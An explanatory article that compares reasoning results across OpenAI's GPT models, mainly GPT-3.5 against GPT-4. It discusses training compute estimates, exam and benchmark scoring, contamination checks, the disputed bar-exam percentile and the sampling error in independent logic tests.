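# Reasoning gains across generations of GPT chatbots and the undisclosed scale of the models

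## The GPT models, reasoning tasks and measures of scale

GPT, short for generative pre-trained transformer, is a series of large language models that the American company OpenAI has released since 2018 and uses to run its chatbot, ChatGPT. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 on a model called GPT-3.5 and released GPT-4 four months later. Scores on many tests of logic, mathematics and exam questions rose sharply between the two, and later generations (numbered steps in the main line of models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-6) have improved much further. Over the same years, OpenAI stopped publishing the size of its leading models and the amount of computation it uses to train them, which makes it hard to determine what improved their reasoning.

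### How OpenAI builds a GPT model

A GPT model is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. These calculations follow a design called the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. According to the investment-research firm Contrary Research, OpenAI built its first GPT model on this design in June 2018. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

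Training starts from random parameters. In pre-training, a program feeds the network passages from a very large body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The loss, which measures error, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, a *p* of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a *p* of one hundredth gives 4.6. The procedure does not refer to logic or arithmetic, but a network that can solve a problem correctly can predict the last line of a worked solution much more easily. This is the usual explanation of why reasoning improves along with prediction.

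Pre-training produces a base model, which does little except continue text. Given an exam question, it may well write more exam questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good answers, then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was pre-trained to predict the next token and then trained with RLHF.

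In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which made another kind of post-training prominent. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before it answers. OpenAI says in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, that this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much such a model thinks before it answers.

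A chatbot is a product built on top of a model, and its name can cover more than one model. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a fast model and a slower reasoning model, with a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 comes as Astra, for the hardest projects, and Sol, for everyday work. Models also change while their names stay the same, so careful testers record the snapshot, or dated version. The version can also depend on where the model is used. According to a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model, the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differed slightly from the one available to developers through the company's programming interface.

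### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Scale, in what follows, means the number of parameters (*N*), the number of tokens that the network processes in training (*D*) and the training compute (*C*), which is the total number of arithmetic operations. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication. A short rule ties the quantities together:

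*C* ≈ 6*ND*

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. When the network processes a token, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters requires a backward pass through the network, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds 4. The rule leaves out some smaller items, mainly the operations that relate tokens to one another across a long text.

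GPT-3 is the standard worked case, because OpenAI's 2020 paper on it gave both inputs, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

*C* ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper's own total is 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The small difference comes from rounding the parameter count, which was nearer 174.6 billion. A machine that performs a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second would need about ten years to complete them.

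Engineers still use the rule. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a developer of coding models, measures compute as 6*ND in its charts. Its results also show how much more training can achieve per FLOP than it did with GPT-3. With about half of GPT-3's compute, Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, at predicting text. Magic estimates that DeepSeek used about 50 times as much compute as it did. For this reason, researchers also speak of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better training methods.

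The formula must be applied carefully to newer models. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters are active for each token, so *N* must be the number of active parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, needs about as much computation per training token as an ordinary model with 50 billion. Reinforcement learning adds computation that 6*ND* leaves out, because the model has to generate its own practice attempts, which takes roughly another 2*N* operations per generated token. *C* also excludes the computation that a reasoning model uses while answering a customer.

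### Reasoning tasks and how testers score them

A reasoning task is a question whose answer one has to work out from given information, in one or more steps, and cannot simply recall. Here is a small one:

*Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov run a race, and no two of them tie. Ana finishes ahead of Ben, Ben finishes ahead of Cleo, and Dov comes in directly behind Ana. Who is third? (A) Ana (B) Ben (C) Cleo (D) Dov*

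No single clue gives the answer. The first two put Ana, Ben and Cleo in order, and the third places Dov between Ana and Ben, so the full order is Ana, Dov, Ben, Cleo and the answer is B. Reasoning is harder to separate from recall than the definition suggests, though, because a model trained on this puzzle could produce "B" from memory. Testers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or their answers in training data.

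Many tests use multiple choice because a program can mark it. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, the model received all the options and had to choose a letter. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, and it should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25% with four options. If a model can solve a share *s* of the questions and guesses among *k* options on the rest, its accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*, so *s* = (*a* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*). An accuracy of 70% therefore corresponds to 60% solved with four options, but only 40% on yes-or-no questions. This correction is crude, since a model may rule out two options and guess between the others, but it helps avoid reading too much into scores near the chance level.

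The score also depends on the prompt, the text the tester gives the model. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. OpenAI gave GPT-4 five examples on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and 25 on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, much like the solution to the race above. This helps because the network runs once for each token it writes, and later runs can build on what earlier runs wrote. A model that must reply with a single letter has only one run to work out the answer. Reasoning models write intermediate steps without being asked, so a difference in score between an old model and a new one may partly reflect how much each wrote before answering.

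### What OpenAI has published about scale

For GPT-3, OpenAI published the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training compute, along with the sources of the training text and the share of each. Anyone could then track the series' growth. In the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, the parameter count rose about 1,500-fold and training compute about 3,800-fold. The table lists the main models from the first to the latest, including o1, which is not part of the numbered series.

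| Model | Release | Parameters | Training data | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books | About 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web documents, 40 GB of text | Not published |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | Not published | Text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 | Not published |
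| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Withheld | Kinds of source only | Withheld |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not published | Kinds of source; data up to October 2023 | Not published |
| o1 | September 2024, as a preview | Not published | Kinds of source only | Not published |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No count; "largest" model so far | Kinds of source only | Not published |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Not published | Kinds of source only | Not published |
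| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Not published | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Not published |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Not published | More than 10 trillion text tokens | Not published |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Not published | More than 10 trillion text tokens | No total; more than 100,000 GPUs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | None known | Possibly covered by the GPT-6 Astra figure | None known |

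OpenAI stopped publishing figures on the scale of its models before it gave any reason for doing so. It never published a technical report for GPT-3.5, and in the post that launched ChatGPT it said little about the underlying model except that it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022.

The omission became explicit with GPT-4, when OpenAI wrote that its report contained "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or training method.

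The company gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models". It planned to share further technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. In that passage, it did not name the third parties or give a date. OpenAI has since published parameter counts for open-weight models such as gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but not for its flagship models.

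OpenAI publishes mostly relative figures about its flagship models. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss by fitting the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c* to small models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Here *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate, but the published chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it gives ratios and no FLOP count. By November 2026 OpenAI had also published how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict code that it kept out of their training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed this as rare transparency from a closed laboratory. That chart plots the results against dates, so it does not show the models' compute either.

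OpenAI publishes summaries of its training content because Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires it to, according to its help page *EU AI Act*. The official form offers three size bands for text, and OpenAI chose the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens, in both *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as it did for GPT-5.5. The band starts at 33 times GPT-3's token count and has no upper limit, so GPT-5.5 shares it with an open model of 3 billion parameters, as the blogger Kieran Maynard points out. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, only the video band changed, from at most 1 million hours to more than 1 million.

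Neither summary gives a parameter count or a compute figure, and the rule for *C* can't narrow the estimate much without *N*. For exactly 10 trillion tokens, *C* would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 100 billion active parameters and ten times that with 1 trillion. The form also has an entry for the size of the data, which can differ from *D* because *D* counts every token processed, including repeats.

The summaries have also been patchy. OpenAI released GPT-5 days after the new rules took effect, with only a very brief description of its data, as the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. The GPT-5.2 summary is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release. When enforcement began in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had a summary but GPT-5.6 Sol did not, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. The GPT-6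 Astra summary was ready the day before release. It extends to later releases "in the model lifecycle", but it is unclear whether that includes GPT-6.2 Astra. The GPT-5.2 summary has the same clause, and GPT-5.5 still received its own summary.

OpenAI has disclosed one hardware figure. It said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that carry out the arithmetic) in Texas, in its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Converting that figure to FLOP would also require knowing the type of chip, the length of the run and the share of their top speed that the chips reached.

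## OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI published a detailed comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in the same report that withheld GPT-4's size. The company tested both models on exams written for people, from the American bar exam to school calculus, and on standard AI benchmarks. GPT-4 did much better on most of them. The size of the improvement depends on how OpenAI ran and scored the tests, and outside researchers have since reworked some of the best-known results.

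### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used recent, publicly available official exam papers and practice exams from study books it bought. It did not train the models specifically for these exams. The law professor Daniel Martin Katz, his fellow researcher Michael Bommarito and the legal AI company Casetext ran the bar exam as outside collaborators, according to Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023).

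OpenAI used different prompts for multiple-choice and free-response questions. The multiple-choice prompt began with solved questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation before the answer. Both models then wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. For most exams, OpenAI refined this method on one paper and took the final score from a single run on a second, held-back paper. It gave the free-response questions as plain instructions, and the model got one attempt at each. One or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the formal essays, and technical answers were marked using the official rubrics.

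OpenAI then converted the marks into exam scores, using the best public approximation of each exam's scoring method. For the GRE, a graduate admissions test, the score is 130 plus 40 times the share of correct answers. GPT-4 got 33 of the 40 quantitative questions right, or 82.5%, so it scored 163. Finally, OpenAI used recent score distributions to find each score's percentile, the share of human test-takers who score lower.

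Of the two models, only GPT-4 could take images as input, which complicates the comparison. When a multiple-choice question had a diagram, GPT-3.5 received a tag with a meaningless filename instead. OpenAI therefore also ran GPT-4 without images.

### Large gains, and some rows that barely moved

The table shows selected results, with approximate percentiles in brackets. The LSAT is the American law school admission test, scored from 120 to 180. AP Calculus BC is a school exam for university credit, graded from 1 to 5. AMC 10 and AMC 12 are mathematics contests for school students, and Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests.

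| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT | 149 (40th) | 161 (83rd) | 163 (88th) |
| GRE Quantitative, of 170 | 147 (25th) | 157 (62nd) | 163 (80th) |
| SAT Math, of 800 | 590 (70th) | 690 (89th) | 700 (89th) |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AMC 12, of 150 | 30 (4th–8th) | 48 (19th–40th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
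| AMC 10, of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| GRE Writing, of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
| Codeforces rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

Image input accounts for little of the gain on the LSAT and none of it on the bar exam or in calculus, but it matters more on GRE Quantitative. By the conversion rule, GPT-3.5 got 17 of the 40 GRE Quantitative questions right, while GPT-4 got 27 without images and 33 with them, so 6 of the 16 extra correct answers came from image input.

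GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 on the AMC 10 by only one correct answer. The contest has 25 questions with five options each, and a correct answer earns six points, so GPT-4's 30 points are five correct answers and GPT-3.5's 36 are six. Blind guessing would average five, so neither model showed much ability on this test. On the harder AMC 12, GPT-4 with images got ten right and GPT-3.5 got five. With 25 questions per test, differences of this size are weak evidence in either direction.

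The Codeforces results are more informative because the problems demand long chains of reasoning and OpenAI took them from recent contests. It gave each model ten attempts at every problem in ten contests of about six problems each, and simulated each contest 100 times to find the rating at which the model would settle. In about half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and got a rating of zero. GPT-4's highest rating in any contest was around 1300 and GPT-3.5's was around 1000, but both models' average ratings were below those of 95% of human competitors. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on the essay exams, where both scored 4 of 6 on GRE Writing and 2 of 5 on each of the two AP English exams.

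### The small effect of post-training

OpenAI tested whether post-training accounted for some of the exam gain by giving the multiple-choice sections to both GPT-4's base model and the post-trained model. Averaged across exams, the base model scored 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pre-training.

The average combines gains and losses on individual exams. The post-trained model scored higher than the base model on GRE Quantitative (67.5% against 57.5%) and lower on AP Microeconomics (76.7% against 90.0%), though these papers had only 40 and 30 questions. The solved examples in the prompt also showed the base model what an answer should look like, which is much of what a model learns in post-training. Because the comparison covers only GPT-4, it cannot show whether size, data or method in pre-training made the difference. OpenAI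 accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models, which is relevant to that question, but loss and exam scores are different measures.

The finding also does not extend to later kinds of post-training. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 808 for GPT-4o (11th percentile) and 1258 for o1-preview (62nd percentile). It credited the jump to reinforcement learning. All the contests took place after the models' training data ended.

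### Benchmarks, and the problem with GSM-8K

For the benchmarks, OpenAI used GPT-4's base model. GPT-4 led on all seven in the report:

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | Grade-school science | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% |
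| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| DROP (F1 score) | Reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 |
| GSM-8K | Grade-school mathematics | 57.1% | 92.0% |

MMLU has four options per question, so correcting for guessing puts the share solved at 60% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. Many MMLU questions, however, test knowledge more than reasoning. The most striking gain is on GSM-8K, where GPT-4 leads by 35 points on word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

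The two scores in that row were obtained under different conditions. OpenAI included parts of the training sets of GSM-8K and a harder benchmark, MATH, in GPT-4's pre-training data. These problems were separate from the test questions and made up a tiny fraction of the data, but they meant GPT-4 had been trained on problems of the same kind and style. OpenAI advised readers to treat the score as something between an ordinary few-shot result and the result of tuning a model for the benchmark. The GPT-3.5 entry has no such note. Both entries list five solved examples, but only the GPT-4 entry also lists a chain of thought.

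A chain of thought can make a larger difference than the gap in the table. *Chain of Draft* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 53.3% on GSM-8K when it had to answer at once and 95.4% when it could write out its steps. If GPT-3.5 really had answered without intermediate steps, readers could learn very little about the two models from the row.

GPT-3.5 probably did write out its reasoning steps in OpenAI's test. In *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, on GSM-8K with several prompts. It scored 15.9% without a chain of thought, 56.1% with one, and 67.0% with a prompt whose examples had more complex solutions. OpenAI's 57.1% is close to the score with a chain of thought and far from the score without one. GSM-8K's examples come with worked solutions, so OpenAI may have included a chain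 of thought without listing it.

Better prompts narrow the gap. In a table of published results in *Toward Adaptive Reasoning in Large Language Models with Thought Rollback* (2024), GPT-4 scores 94.6% and GPT-3.5-turbo 80.8% with the same type of five-example, chain-of-thought prompt, a difference of about 14 points instead of 35. However, GPT-3.5-turbo may not be the exact version that OpenAI tested, and using the same type of prompt does not remove any advantage GPT-4 gained from training on the benchmark's training set. The remaining gain is still considerable, since the share of wrong answers falls from 19.2% to 5.4%. Testing the models on newly written versions of GSM-8K could show how much of that gain comes from familiarity with the benchmark.

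### OpenAI's check for questions seen in training

OpenAI used a benchmark's training set deliberately, but test questions could also have ended up in GPT-4's training data by accident. To look for them, OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from its exam questions and pre-training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and searched the training data for them. If any of the three appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then calculated a second score from the other questions and reported the lower of the two.

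The contamination check flagged none of the bar exam questions, 35% of GRE Quantitative and 39% of the LSAT. Without the flagged questions, GPT-4's LSAT score rose from 163 to 169 and its GRE Quantitative score from 163 to 165. OpenAI reported the lower score, 163, for both. On the LSAT, GPT-4 had correctly answered 25 of the 39 flagged questions (64%) and 51 of the 61 others (84%). Across all the exams, removing flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results.

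If GPT-4 had memorised the answers to the flagged LSAT questions, it should have done better on them than on the others. The flagged questions may have been harder, or the training data may have contained them without their answers, which the check did not look for. Either way, these results count against the idea that word-for-word recall produced the LSAT gain.

These results are much weaker evidence about looser recall. If a website had reworded a question so that only a fifth of its 50-character strings survived, the check's three random picks would all miss the match about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A version with new names and numbers throughout could escape detection altogether. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match. It also did not check the post-training data, which it considered too small to matter. Some exams had too little left to rescore, because the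 check flagged both GRE Writing tasks and 92% of AP English Literature.

### Coding problems from before and after the cutoff

Researchers can use Codeforces problems to check for contamination without access to the training data. New problems appear regularly, and nearly all of GPT-4's pre-training data dated from September 2021 or earlier. If GPT-4 worked out its answers, it should have done about equally well on older and newer problems of the same difficulty.

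In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew attention to the gap between the model's results on older and newer programming problems. Horace He, a machine-learning engineer, had found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from throughout 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

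These were small, informal trials, but a much larger one found the same pattern. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems, grouped by the site's difficulty ratings. Its success rate on easy problems was 81.4% for those published up to September 2021 and 11.7% for later ones. On medium problems it fell from 43.7% to zero, and on hard ones from 11.4% to zero. A gradual change in the style of the contests could hardly explain such a sudden drop at the month the training data ended.

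*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports a similar effect in the later GPT-4o, whose success rate on Java problems fell from 52.0% to 32.8% after its own cutoff.

This evidence shows that GPT-4 could score very well on public problems of a kind it could barely solve when they were new. It does not lower the Codeforces rating in OpenAI's table. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI had used recent contests for that rating, which is why it was so poor. The evidence matters for the other exams, where OpenAI mostly used public papers and nobody could split the questions cleanly by date.

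Recall of training data would skew the comparison if it helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, tested both models, which had a September 2021 cutoff, on about 8,100 Codeforces problems. They also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For problems from before the cutoff, each unit increase in the logarithm of that count raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for GPT-3.5. For later problems, neither model showed a statistically significant link between the count and passing at the usual 5% level. GPT-4 thus seems to have gained somewhat more from exposure, which would widen its lead on old public questions.

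Roberts and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to solve problems at every level of difficulty, both before and after the training cutoff. On Project Euler, a site of harder mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any problem from after the cutoff, so they could not see a difference.

A new university exam also points to a real but smaller gain. For *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) copied GPT-3.5's answers by hand onto an exam sheet for their algorithms course at the University of Tübingen and mixed it in with those of about 200 students. The graders, who did not know, gave it 20.5 points out of 40, just enough to pass. GPT-4 later scored 24, about the student average, but its grading was not blind. The questions resembled much that is available online, and the prompt's request for short answers may have lowered both models'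 scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that professional exams reward knowledge of the subject more than practical skill, and that a language model has read so many similar questions that it can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs. This would apply even if every question were new. It is a good reason not to infer from GPT-4's bar exam score that it could do a lawyer's job. The objection is weaker against the comparison with GPT-3.5, which had the same kind of advantage, but it makes it harder to say how much of the gain was in reasoning and how much in knowledge.

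### The bar exam percentile

Contamination is less of a concern for the bar exam because OpenAI's check found no matches and the multiple-choice questions were official ones that had to be bought. The disputed claim is that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted the score of 298 for the sake of argument and asked which test-takers OpenAI had compared it with.

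OpenAI cited no source for the percentile, and the body that writes the exam does not publish one. The closest match Martínez found was a chart from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. He therefore recalculated the percentile for other groups:

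| Comparison group | GPT-3.5 overall | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 2nd | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from another Illinois chart. For the last two groups, Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution. First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and because examiners scale the essays to match, he doubled this to get an overall average of 287.6. He inferred the spread from the pass rate in New York, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6)/35 ≈ 0.30 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile. The estimate changes only slightly if the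 standard deviation is 30 points (64th percentile) or 40 points (60th percentile).

To compare GPT-4 only with candidates who passed, he removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. This excludes about 31% of first-time candidates, so GPT-4's percentile becomes (0.62 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45. His abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but his method and his tables both give the 45th.

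Martínez also examined the score itself. When he repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly on average, almost exactly the original 75.7%. Accuracy again depended on the prompt: it was 70.9% with a bare instruction and 79.5% with solved examples and a carefully written prompt. He was more concerned about the essays, because the original researchers had marked them against sample answers from Maryland, without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners receive. Independent lawyers also marked blinded samples, however, and their marks were as high or higher. If the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile among July candidates. GPT-4 would have to lose 28 points to fail the exam.

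According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez has the better case on the choice of comparison group, since "top 10% of test takers" suggests candidates in general, not a sitting made up largely of people who had failed before. But his correction lowers GPT-3.5's percentile as well. Against first-time candidates, the gain shrinks from 80 percentile points to 60. The 85-point difference in scores is unchanged, from 57 points below the usual pass mark to 28 above it. Martínez calls the improvement impressive, arguably more so because GPT-3.5 started lower than OpenAI reported.

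## Independent tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fixed questions

OpenAI chose the tests for its own comparison and scored most of the answers. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, outside researchers began testing both models on other question sets. They almost always found GPT-4 ahead, often by around 20 percentage points. Several of these tests were small, though, or were not run the same way on both models. In one case, GPT-4 led at first, but GPT-3.5 scored higher when the researchers repeated the questions three months later.

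### Logic questions from civil-service and law exams

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) used multiple-choice questions from exams that test logic. The LogiQA questions come from the Chinese civil-service exam, translated into English, while the ReClor and AR-LSAT questions come from the LSAT. The researchers also collected civil-service questions from 2022, which were too recent to be in either model's main training data.

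One question of this kind describes a seminar with 18 participants. At least five of the young teachers are women, at least six of the female teachers are past middle age, and at least seven of the young women are teachers. The first and third clues both count young female teachers, so only the larger number, seven, matters. Adding the six older female teachers gives at least 13 female teachers, which is the correct option.

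The researchers tested ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, on whole question sets through OpenAI's programming interface, with one solved example before each question. For GPT-4, they typed about 100 questions per set into the chat window. In October, *GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) reported a second round of tests by largely the same team, using whole sets and the programming interface for both models.

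| Question set | GPT-3.5, April | GPT-4, April, by hand | GPT-3.5, October | GPT-4, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 52.4% | 75.3% (73 of 97) | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| ReClor | 57.4% | 92.0% (92 of 100) | 57.4% | 87.2% |
| New civil-service questions | 38.4% | 48.2% (54 of 112) | 38.4% | 58.5% |
| AR-LSAT | 20.4% | 18.3% (19 of 104) | 51.5% | 73.1% |

### Sampling error in the April results

A score on 97 questions is only an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. If a model answers a share *p* of them correctly, its score on *n* random questions will typically miss *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the standard error. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the errors combine:

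SE = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

LogiQA has 1,572 test questions, and GPT-3.5 answered all of them. The standard error of GPT-4's 22.9-point lead is therefore

√(0.753 × 0.247/97 + 0.524 × 0.476/1,572) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 14 to 32 points. GPT-4 was clearly better on LogiQA, but the test could not say whether it was a little better or enormously better. Over 90% of the variance comes from GPT-4's small sample, so testing GPT-3.5 on more questions would have helped very little.

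On the new civil-service questions, GPT-4's lead was 9.8 points with a standard error of 4.9, giving an interval of about 0 to 19 points, so the April data barely show a gain. Liu and colleagues concluded that both models struggle with unfamiliar questions, and both did score lower on the new set. But GPT-4's smaller lead on that set was weak evidence that its advantage depended on familiar material.

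AR-LSAT questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%, and neither model's earlier score differed significantly from that. In October, *GLoRE* reported scores of 51.5% for GPT-3.5 and 73.1% for GPT-4 on the same set. In the table of hand-tested GPT-4 results, the AR-LSAT figure rose from 19 correct out of 104 to 87, while those for LogiQA and ReClor did not change. *GLoRE* does not explain the difference in the AR-LSAT results.

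The instructions printed in the April paper told the model to choose among four options, although each puzzle had five. This may partly explain the low scores, but a perfect solver limited to four options could still have scored about 80%. Both models went from chance level to well above it, so the most likely explanation is a fault in the April data or answer key. The original result should not count as evidence that GPT-4 could not solve these puzzles.

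### The effect of a shared conversation

Standard errors account only for chance in which questions are sampled, not for differences in how the models were tested. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-4 seemed to answer better after about eight questions in the same conversation, even though nobody told it which answers were right.

To check, they asked 20 of the new civil-service questions first in one shared conversation and then each in a fresh one. GPT-4 got 9 right in the shared conversation and 5 in the fresh ones. On 20 questions from ConTRoL, a set that asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, it got 13 and 7. Neither result is conclusive alone, but the combined scores are 22 of 40 and 12 of 40, a difference of 25 points with a standard error of about 11, assuming the answers are independent.

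This is probably because a model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation. Previous questions and answers can serve as examples of the task, even if no one corrects the answers. GPT-3.5 had only one example per question, so a long chat could have given GPT-4 an unfair advantage.

The April paper also reports a small trial of chain-of-thought prompting. Liu and colleagues took 20 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, added an instruction to think step by step, and got four correct answers. The trial had no control, and a model's answers vary between attempts, so GPT-4 might have got some of these right if asked again without the instruction.

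### Both models under the same conditions

The October study removed the problem of the shared conversation, and GPT-4 still led by 19.9 points on LogiQA (standard error about 1.7) and by 20.1 points on the 1,354 new civil-service questions (standard error about 1.9). Its lead on the new questions was double the small lead measured in the April test.

The hand-tested sample had thus understated GPT-4's score on those questions by about 10 points, or two standard errors. A shared conversation should have raised the score, so either the sample was unusually hard or some other condition differed. When the team extended the sample to 150 questions, GPT-4 still got only 50.7%.

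Both models scored about 14 points lower on the new questions than on LogiQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have been trained on the older material. That could have raised both LogiQA scores, but it can't explain the gap between the models, which is the same on both sets.

The new set also has fewer questions about whether something belongs to a category and more about "either–or" statements. On LogiQA, GPT-4 got 95% of the category questions right and GPT-3.5 got 84%, but on the "either–or" questions they got 27% and 16%. The new set would therefore have been harder even for a model that had never seen an old exam.

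Across all twelve question sets in *GLoRE*, the average score rose from 52.1% for GPT-3.5 to 66.3% for GPT-4. This gain is smaller than the one on the exam questions because results on the other sets were weak. On ConTRoL, GPT-4 scored 56.4% and GPT-3.5 58.5%, a statistical tie. RuleTaker and ProofWriter present artificial facts and rules and ask whether a statement follows, so guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored about 60% on each and GPT-3.5 about 54%. Each of these two sets has some 10,000 questions, so the gain is real, but neither model did well.

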